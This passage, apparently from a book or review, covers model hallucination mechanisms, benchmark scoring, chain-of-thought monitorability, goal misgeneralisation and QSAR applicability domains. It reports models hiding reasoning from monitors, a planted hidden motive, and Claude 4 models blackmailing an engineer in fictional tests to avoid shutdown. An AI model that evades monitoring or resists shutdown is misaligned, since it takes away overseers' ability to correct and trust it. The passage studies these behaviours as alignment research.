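| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Known-answer and known-person features down | Eventually declines |

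Most of the results fit the account, but the third does not. The researchers also had to change the features by large amounts compared with their normal activity, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Such large changes risk putting a network into a state that no real question produces, as Grant and colleagues described. The experiments show that these features can switch an apology off, but are weaker evidence of how much the features contribute in ordinary use.

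### A familiar name without the facts

The questions about papers show how the arrangement can fail. Claude said it couldn't confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers who wrote the study. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, who is much better known, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write.

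Several features that had been active for Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. Claude apparently recognised the name, which was enough to turn off its default of not answering, and then produced a plausible title because it had no correct one. This example is more convincing than the one in which Batkin plays chess, because nobody activated the features artificially.

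Familiarity with a name works much like a shortcut for judging whether the model can answer, because a name that appears often in training data usually appears with facts about the person. The shortcut fails when someone asks for an obscure fact about a well-known person. If this mechanism is general, such questions are riskier than questions about complete strangers, for whom the model still defaults to not answering.

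An attribution over the words of the question would probably not expose the error, because it would presumably give much of the credit to "Karpathy" and "paper" whether the title was right or wrong. An account of the mechanism is more informative. It shows an engineer that the model answered because the name was familiar, when it should have answered only if it had the fact. A user needs only the answer "I don't know", and the fault is that the model doesn't give it.

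### The same signal in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in smaller models that anyone can download. They asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

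The researchers then looked for features that were active on the last part of a name. A feature active for 85% of unknown names and 5% of known ones, for example, has a separation score of 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. They calculated this score for each of the four types of item and chose the feature with the highest minimum score, so a feature that worked only for songs would not be chosen. The best features were in the middle layers of the network. One was active for "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", none of which exist. The unknown-item features were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

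To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, 100 questions about unknown items. The unmodified model declined to answer some of them. With the unknown-item feature turned up, it declined almost all of them, whatever the type of item. Turning up the known-item feature reduced refusals slightly and made the model invent facts about the non-existent Wilson Brown.

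These changes were also large, about twice the size of the model's normal internal state. A second experiment avoids that problem by taking something away instead of adding it. The researchers altered the network's weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-item direction, and refusals fell sharply. This makes it more likely that the model normally uses the feature to decline.

The researchers found the features in the base model, which had only been pretrained, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected an existing signal of familiarity to a new behaviour. That would explain why developers can teach a model to decline questions about people it does not know without training it on each of them.

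The unknown-item feature also interferes with recall. A language model has components called attention heads that copy information from one position in the text to another, and some of them extract facts from a name. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Turning up the unknown-item feature reduced their attention even to known names.

A model can recognise a name and still give a wrong answer about it. In a further test, the researchers left out the questions a model had declined to answer and looked for features whose activity just before the answer began separated right answers from wrong ones. For the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, the best feature had an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary texts about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. A warning based on this feature would be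 much better than guessing, but would miss many invented answers or interrupt many correct ones.

### How far the account extends

The two studies cover Claude 3.5 Haiku, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama than in Gemma 2 2B. Finding similar results in models from three companies is encouraging, since the studies used different methods to find the features. But all these models are old and most are small, so neither study shows that the best current models work this way.

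The tests also cover only one kind of question, which asks for a single fact about something named. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the models may lack other forms of self-knowledge and that this one may be specific to recalling facts. For instance, a question about a flaw in a legal argument may contain no unfamiliar name to trigger the signal.

Ferrando and colleagues discarded items about which a model got only one fact right, which removed many of the cases that resemble Karpathy's, in which a model knows a little. The features separate known items from unknown ones well, but the boundary of the domain of competence lies among the items a model partly knows. The main evidence about those items is Anthropic's single example. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they tried, and that they chose their published examples from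 the successes.

### Why a model that imitates text invents facts

The mechanism explains how a trained model declines or invents an answer, but not why models still invent so many answers after training. Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to pretraining and partly to the way developers score finished models.

For pretraining, they compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. A test contains equal shares of valid statements, drawn from the training distribution, and random errors. A language model can take this test as a classifier if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The researchers prove that

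err ≥ 2 · err_class − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are wrong, and err_class is its error rate as a classifier. The last term, δ, is the absolute difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their true total. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small.

The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake. If the classifier accepts many errors, the model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so the model will often write errors. If the classifier rejects many valid statements, then rejected statements make up a large share of the real text. When δ is small, the model gives rejected statements about the same total share. Valid statements account for only a little of that share, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so most of it goes to errors.

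A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V| / |E| is about 0.003. If the classifier misjudges 10% of the test and δ is zero, at least 0.20 − 0.003, or 19.7%, of the model's statements about birthdays are wrong. No pattern links people's names to their birthdays, so a classifier can only guess about a birthday that is missing from the training text.

A simpler bound comes from counting the facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because when a fifth of a large sample consists of facts seen only once, about a fifth of the next facts will be new.

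This result doesn't mean that a model must invent answers. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never be wrong, as Kalai and colleagues point out, but it would be very bad at imitating the training text. The result applies to models that pretraining has made good at imitating that text.

The counting bound comes from an earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this theory has no notion of truth, so it counts anything the source of the training documents could contain as a fact. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The newer version avoids this by letting the researcher choose which statements count as errors, but it still assumes that the training text contains no errors.

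### Why scoring rewards guessing

Fine-tuning could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen because developers judge their models mostly by tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model scores higher on average on such tests if it always guesses, since even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

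Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, Model A replies "I don't know", while Model B guesses and gets four right. The table shows their scores under the usual rule and under one that takes away three points for each wrong answer.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right 1, "I don't know" 0, wrong 0 | 60 | 64 |
| Right 1, "I don't know" 0, wrong −3 | 60 | −44 |

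Under the usual rule, Model B ranks first despite 36 false statements. In general, if a wrong answer costs k points and the model's best answer has probability p of being right, a guess earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

and "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing pays when p > k / (1 + k). With k = 0, any chance at all is enough. With k = 3 the average is 4p − 3, so guessing pays only above 75% confidence, and with k = 9 only above 90%. This is Chow's rule with exam marks in place of losses.

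Researchers already have tests designed to catch hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests can't outweigh the many others that reward guessing. They want developers of the main tests to change their scoring. They cite the 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which reported that hallucination tests had struggled to gain acceptance among AI researchers. Their argument is reasonable if companies care most about the well-known rankings, but companies also train for other things. Google included examples of refusals in Gemma 2's training to reduce hallucinations, and Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, so scoring can't be the only influence on how a model behaves.

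A more serious objection is that a penalty, like Chow's rule, helps only if the model estimates p well. A model that reports 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time would still answer, and would lose an average of 0.6 points per question under the three-point rule. Repeated training with such a penalty might improve the estimate, but stating the rule in the question won't. DeepSeek-V3 gave three birthdays although the researchers had told it to answer only if it knew. In the case of Karpathy's paper, the error seems to start even earlier, with a signal that a familiar name can trigger even when the model doesn't have the fact.

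As with refusals in the eye clinics, different uses need different penalties, so a public ranking with a single penalty can't suit them all, though telling the model the penalty with each question would let one test cover several uses. If the penalty is too high, a model can also do well by declining questions it would have answered correctly. Results should therefore include how often a model invents an answer to a question it can't answer, and how often it declines one that it can. In the example, Model B's usual score would be a respectable 64%, even though it invents answers to 36 of the 40 hard questions (90%).

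### Reasoning that the model does not write down

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning may not show a user that the model is guessing, because a model can take steps that it doesn't write, and the steps it does write may not describe what produced the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues showed that a model can use an intermediate step that does not appear in its output. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", without first writing "Texas". Inside the model, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

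Newer models can do far more of this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before release and studies how well other programs can monitor them. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

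凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account, gives some of the institute's figures. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested solved problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they still had trouble sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. That result doesn't show how often models leave things out without being asked.

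OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces part of the trend to pretraining. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing out their steps, and some changes in network design have the same effect. Models can also gain more control over what their written reasoning contains through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, or through training on text from other models. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

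AISI and OpenAI mainly want to catch harmful actions, and written reasoning may be good enough for that even if it is incomplete. But how well it explains an answer near the limit of a model's competence probably depends on the question. If a model cannot solve a problem without written working, the working is part of how it gets the answer, and a reader who finds a faulty step has probably found the cause of an error. The 40-minute result means that fewer problems now require written working.

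A model that lacks a person's birthday can't derive it, however long it writes. It may produce several sensible sentences about who the person is and then a date that doesn't follow from any of them. Written reasoning is therefore least likely to help with invented facts, unless the model writes that it has no source for the date.

Asking the model whether it knows something is not a reliable check either. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew various items, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. The model had features that separated known from unknown names well, but changing them moved its yes-or-no answer only slightly, so most of its internal information about familiarity did not reach that answer.

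*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* explains that conversation can't settle how much a model can report about its internal states, because a true report and an invented one can look the same. The study instead inserted the activity for a known concept into a model and then asked the model about its state. Models sometimes detected the inserted concept and named it correctly, but only in certain conditions.

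### Translating internal activity into text

If a model's written reasoning leaves things out, researchers can try to read its internal activity directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes this as increasingly urgent at Anthropic because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

One method produces an explanation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two more copies of the model they want to explain. The first receives a list of numbers h from inside the original model and writes a short text about it. The second receives only the text and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training adjusts both copies to minimise

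average of ‖h − reconstruction from the text‖²

A text that captures more of what the numbers represent should allow a better reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the numbers.

This goal does not require the text to be true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside critique, makes this objection, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge it. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which a false sentence reliably stands for some pattern of numbers. The researchers reduce this risk by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of text and by penalising the writing copy if it moves too far from normal language.

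The researchers also tested whether a translation describes something that affects the output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that ends in "rabbit", the translation mentioned a rabbit before the model had begun the line. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the translation to fit "mouse" instead, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's internal state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is fair evidence that the translation described a real, though incomplete, plan.

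In another case, early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. The explanation was useful because it pointed to something engineers could check and fix.

The translations contain hallucinations of their own. For a text about a historical dynasty, the translator may name a particular king whom the text never mentions. This resembles the error about Karpathy's paper, where the title was wrong even though the field was right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually correct even when the details aren't, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the translations of neighbouring words.

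A reader can catch the invented king by checking the original text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch because there is no original to check. The translator is also a learned system with its own domain of competence. It was trained on activity from text similar to that used in pretraining, so its account may be less accurate when the model is in a very unusual situation, which is when an engineer most needs it.

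Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an automated investigator had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Using translations of the model's internal states into words, the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data that had created the motive, compared with less than 3% using other tools. The method takes a lot of computation because the translator writes hundreds of words or word fragments for every internal state it reads. Anthropic therefore considered it impractical for reading every word of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring of a model during training.

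## A game agent that keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal

In Anthropic's test, the investigator was looking for a motive that researchers had planted. An AI system can also acquire an unintended goal in ordinary training. The best-known demonstration uses a simple video game called CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The program that controls the character, called an agent, learns from the rewards its actions earn, a method called reinforcement learning.

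Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin, which always lay next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The trained agents reliably reached it. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before.

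An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, which suggests that most of the first agent's successes were accidents too.

Langosco and colleagues made the failures much rarer by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and randomizing more levels helped further. The same remedy was less effective in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within an area around the corner during training, but agents continued to rely on the corner until the area was quite large.

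### Why skill and confidence give no warning

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent still acts capably in new conditions but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. It resembles the shortcuts in the X-ray classifiers, except that the misleading cue guides a whole series of actions. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a failure as goal misgeneralisation, rather than a loss of competence, only if the system can achieve the intended goal in the new conditions, perhaps after a little extra training.

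Shah and colleagues use a game agent to show the difference between losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal. The agent earns points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it learned to follow an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of competence. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still navigated well, but it followed the partner and kept losing points. It did worse than an agent that did nothing, which would usually have scored about zero.

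An observer watching for clumsy behaviour would therefore miss the problem, and the agent's own uncertainty doesn't help much either. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. A second agent, trained with coins in random places, then chose the next move. This raised the number of coins collected, but the first agent rarely asked when it met the misplaced coin. It mostly asked at the end wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than asking when unsure. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual image worked about as well as asking at random, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels.

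### Which part of the environment changed

Wibowo and colleagues divide an agent's interaction with its environment into five parts, any of which can shift:

- the state in which an episode starts
- how that state appears to the agent
- how the agent's learned policy is carried out, for example on less precise hardware
- how the state changes after each action
- how the environment gives rewards.

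They count any layout fixed at the start of an episode as part of the starting state, which includes the coin's new position. Moving the coin is also a covariate shift, because the agent should still fetch it. The table applies their scheme to this and other examples.

| Example | What changed | Part of the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Position of the coin | Starting state |
| Maze | Position of the cheese | Starting state |
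| Keys and chests | Keys outnumber chests instead of the reverse | Starting state |
| Spheres, view upside down | The picture the agent receives | Observation |
| Spheres, misleading partner | The partner's route | State changes, if the partner counts as part of the environment |
| Chopping trees | Only the agent's own skill | None |

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys became plentiful, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

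Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping example doesn't count as a shift under Wibowo and colleagues' definition. The agent earned points for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more points. Once it was good enough, it cleared the forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. The rules never changed, so a monitor that checked only the environment would have found nothing wrong. The rule for giving rewards also stayed the same in all six examples.

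### How a wrong goal survives training

Training can correct a wrong goal only in levels where pursuing it costs something. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analyse what happens when such levels are rare. They define an agent's regret in a level as the gap between the best possible average score and its own:

regret = best possible score − agent's score

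Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 0.5% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.005 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best average score, it may produce this agent. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of the levels the agent faces after training, the average loss could be as high as 0.9. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that if the training situations fit two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in other situations.

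Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose repeatedly choosing the training levels in which the agent's regret is greatest. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is far from the corner, so it gets more of those levels. They proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum will score within that margin of the best possible score under any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, existing versions of the method failed less often than ordinary training, but still failed sometimes. Developers don't have to guess the wrong goal in advance, but they must be able to generate levels that reveal it and have a correct reward in those levels, which is much easier in a maze than in a hospital or an office.

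### Could an explanation have exposed the goal?

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had already studied a CoinRun agent with the coin in its usual place. They found features in its network that responded to coins, enemies, walls and rotating saws. Attributions showed that coins raised the network's value estimate, which is its prediction of future reward, and that hazards lowered it.

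The researchers tested this explanation by editing the network to make it less sensitive to saws. The agent then failed 12.76% of levels because of a saw, up from 0.37%, and the edit had no measurable effect on its other abilities. This is good evidence that the explanation was accurate about saws, but the researchers did not run the same test for coins.

An engineer who saw the coin highlighted as a good sign would probably have concluded that the agent was after coins. But other researchers later ran the same published model in levels with the coin moved, and it also went on to the end of the level unless it hit the coin by accident. The original analysis did contain one hint, though only someone who already knew that the wall matters would have found it suspicious. The value estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a yellow-brown background shape, which was next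 to a wall, for a coin.

Hilton and colleagues suggest that understandable features tend to form only for things that vary in training, though they call this hypothesis highly unproven. CoinRun's layouts varied, but the coin was always at the end of the level. The network never had to learn the value of a coin anywhere else, so an explanation based on ordinary levels couldn't reveal that value.

Langosco and colleagues' attribution maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. This might have raised suspicion before anyone moved the coin, but they concluded only that the wall seemed to matter more. They got clearer evidence by measuring the agent's value estimate on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. An engineer could run this test before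 release, but anyone who thinks of removing the coin could just as easily move it and watch what the agent does.

The agent's moves come from the policy, an output separate from the value estimate. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The policy had apparently learned to go right. Even a perfect explanation of the value estimate would therefore have given the wrong reason for the agent's movements.

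Trinh and colleagues suspect that their agent's internal state did not represent the coin. They trained a program on levels with moved coins to decide when the agent should request help. When the program received the raw picture, it requested help 11.4% of the time with the coin visible and never without it. When it received only the activity near the end of the agent's network, it requested help less often with the coin visible (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. Hilton and colleagues did find a coin feature, but in an earlier layer of a different agent. A network might detect the coin early and discard the information before choosing an action.

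### Does the agent really have a goal?

Some researchers object that "goal" reads too much into a learned policy. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internal states. Observers can easily misidentify an agent's goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, seeming to prefer colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gave agents the same choice and traced an apparent preference for shape to the colour channel an agent happened to use. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent that looks for red may go to the red line without responding to its shape.

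Shah and colleagues reply that their definition doesn't require a desire or an internal representation of a goal. The agent's behaviour only has to look like a good attempt at some task. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises as the view that a system can only be more or less well described as an agent. Langosco and colleagues turned the idea into a test that compares two explanations of a path τ:

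p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum runs over possible goals R and the second over simple fixed rules d for reacting to whatever is in front of the agent. The weights η give the plausibility of each goal or rule before anyone sees the path. In a small grid world, paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, compared with 7% for paths that wandered at random. The researchers generated these paths by rule, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so this result doesn't settle whether the CoinRun agent pursues a goal or follows fixed rules.

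A better defence of the word is that it helps predict behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to fetch one object, or one object and then another. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen. From part of the choices, they calculated a score for each object and used it to predict the rest:

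P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

For about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Nothing in training had required such consistent choices. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, so an engineer who knew only the latest task could misjudge what the agent would do.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) provides a test for whether an agent intended an outcome, without having to identify the agent's actual goal. If an agent behaves in a certain way in order to get the coin, its behaviour should change when it is guaranteed the coin anyway. The ordinary CoinRun agent's behaviour doesn't change, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. Testing for one outcome is less ambitious than finding the true goal, but it is more useful to a developer who mainly needs to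 know whether the agent learned the intended goal.

### How far alignment training carries

The same worry applies to language models that act as agents, because their developers can't train them on every situation they will meet. In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to safety training that had consisted mostly of chats without tools, whereas the models could use tools in the tests. They think the models fell back on patterns from pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

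In Wibowo and colleagues' scheme, the starting state had changed because the model began with a new role and new information. The effects of its outputs had also changed, since a tool call can do things that a chat reply can't. This is a looser case than CoinRun because the tests don't establish that the model was pursuing one stable goal. But in both cases, a system could behave well in training and badly elsewhere.

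The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
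| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas improved the test scores but not the results of separate automated audits. The model trained to give advice did best in the audits, even though in its training examples the user faced the dilemma and the model had no action to take. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers did not have Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

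In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if they first learn from documents describing different principles. As with Brown and Young's maze agents, the effect of the last stage of training depended on earlier training.

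These results support teaching reasons as well as actions, but they don't show that a model's stated reasons produce its behaviour. Making the training chats more varied also helped. Adding tool descriptions to harmful requests in those chats made the model improve faster on the dilemmas, even though it never needed the tools.

Training a model on a test also makes the test much less useful as a warning. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to receive the broader training.

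## Why limits and explanations are studied apart, and how chemistry joined them

Developers can't test an agent in every situation it will meet, and chemical regulators have a similar problem with substances that no laboratory has fully tested. They partly fill the gap with quantitative structure–activity relationships (QSARs), which are models that predict a property, such as toxicity, from a chemical's structure. Since 2007, the EU's chemicals law, REACH, has let companies use QSAR predictions where experimental data are lacking, provided they can show that the model is valid. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues explain in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (2012) that a valid model must satisfy five principles from 2004. The principles cover both a model's limits and the reasons behind its predictions.

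### Five principles for judging a model

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list the information that should accompany a model when a regulator considers it:

- a defined endpoint, which is the property the model predicts
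- an unambiguous algorithm
- a defined domain of applicability
- appropriate measures of goodness-of-fit, robustness and predictivity
- a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

The domain of applicability, chemistry's version of a domain of competence, is the range of chemicals for which the model's predictions have a given reliability. A mechanistic interpretation is a kind of explanation that connects the features the model uses, such as how readily a chemical dissolves in fat, to a process that could produce the effect.

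The demand for an explanation is weaker than the demand for a domain. According to the OECD's notes, a model with no known mechanism can still be useful to a regulator, and developers need only consider whether a mechanism might exist and document any link they find. But the two principles overlap, because the notes include mechanisms of action among the limits on a model's domain. For example, a model fitted to chemicals that harm fish in one way may fail on a chemical that harms them in another.

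The OECD's guidance on the principles (2007) describes a resulting trade-off. A developer can build a separate model for each mechanism, with a narrow domain and a clear reason for each estimate, or one general model, which covers more chemicals but gives a less explicit account of why a particular one is toxic. Neural networks fit the principles poorly. The guidance uses them as an example of algorithms that are hard to define apart from how they learned, so users have to rely on validation.

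### Distance from the training chemicals

Many QSARs are regression models, which add up weighted descriptors, the numbers that describe a chemical. Chemists often define the domain of such a model by leverage, a measure of how far a chemical lies from the centre of the training set:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here X is a table with one row for each training chemical, containing its descriptor values and a 1 for the formula's constant term, and x holds the same numbers for the new chemical. Leverage rises with the Mahalanobis distance, which image researchers use to detect unfamiliar pictures. *Probing the origins of human acetylcholinesterase inhibition via QSAR modeling* gives the usual warning level as

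h* = 3(p + 1) / n

for p descriptors and n training chemicals. With 4 descriptors and 50 chemicals, the warning level is 3 × 5 / 50 = 0.30. The average leverage of the training chemicals is (p + 1) / n, or 0.10, so the test flags anything above three times the average.

If the property depends on the descriptors in the way the formula assumes, the variance of the predicted average is the leverage, h, times the variance of the random errors. A chemical with high leverage therefore has a less certain prediction. But the leverage test can't show whether the assumption is true.

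An example with one descriptor shows where this matters. The formula then becomes

h = 1/n + (x − mean)² / Σ(xᵢ − mean)²

and the warning level for 50 chemicals is 3 × 2 / 50 = 0.12. Suppose 25 of the training chemicals have a descriptor value of 2 and the other 25 have a value of 4, so the mean is 3.

| Descriptor value | Training chemicals with this value | Leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
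| 2 | 25 | 0.04 | Inside |
| 3 | 0 | 0.02 | Inside |
| 4 | 25 | 0.04 | Inside |
| 6 | 0 | 0.20 | Outside |

The chemical at 3 has the lowest leverage, although the training set contains nothing like it. If the two groups act by different mechanisms, the straight line between them may be meaningless.

Sahigara and colleagues explain that two simpler methods also miss such gaps. One uses the smallest and largest values of each descriptor, and the other draws the smallest convex shape around the training chemicals. Methods that estimate how densely the training chemicals fill each region can find the gaps. They found no strict rules for setting distance thresholds, so they compared prediction errors inside and outside each proposed domain. If a model predicts more accurately outside the boundary than inside, the boundary is probably in the wrong place.

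Leverage also doesn't depend on whether the model's prediction for a chemical is correct. *PLS and N-PLS based MIA-QSPR modeling of the photodegradation half-lives* therefore treats a chemical as outside the domain if the gap between its predicted and measured values is unusually large, even if its leverage is low. This helps find odd cases among tested chemicals, but it can't be used on untested ones because they have no measured value.

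### Checking one prediction at a time

Regulators learned from experience with the 2004 principles that a valid model can still produce an unacceptable prediction. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds four principles for individual predictions: the input should be correct, the substance should be within the model's domain, the prediction should be reliable, and the outcome should suit the regulatory purpose. An assessor works through a checklist and rates the uncertainty of each item as low, medium or high.

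If the substance is clearly outside the domain, the assessor should normally stop there. In borderline cases, the decision depends on reliability checks, including how well the model predicts similar substances and whether the prediction fits known mechanisms. For example, some chemicals cause skin allergies by binding to proteins. If a model predicts that a substance is harmless to the skin but chemists know that it binds to proteins, the user has to explain the conflict. Such a substance could have ordinary descriptor values and pass the leverage test, so the assessor can find a possible error by checking the mechanism that they would miss by measuring only distance from the training data.

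The framework also includes a warning about models that search a molecule for fragments associated with harm. When such a model finds none, the substance may be safe, or it may contain a harmful fragment that the model never learned.

Sahigara and colleagues describe a procedure that applies these checks in sequence. It tests whether the substance's physical properties are within the range of the training set, whether its structure resembles chemicals that the model predicts correctly, whether its mechanism fits, and whether the model can reliably simulate how the body transforms it. A substance has to pass all four stages to count as inside the domain, so the domain is defined partly by mechanism.

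A prediction inside the domain can still be useless for a particular decision. If the legal limit for solubility is 0.10 mg per litre and a model predicts 0.09 with high uncertainty, the regulator can't tell which side of the limit the substance is on. The 2024 second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* adds a standard form for results that combine several predictions.

### Many names for a model's limits

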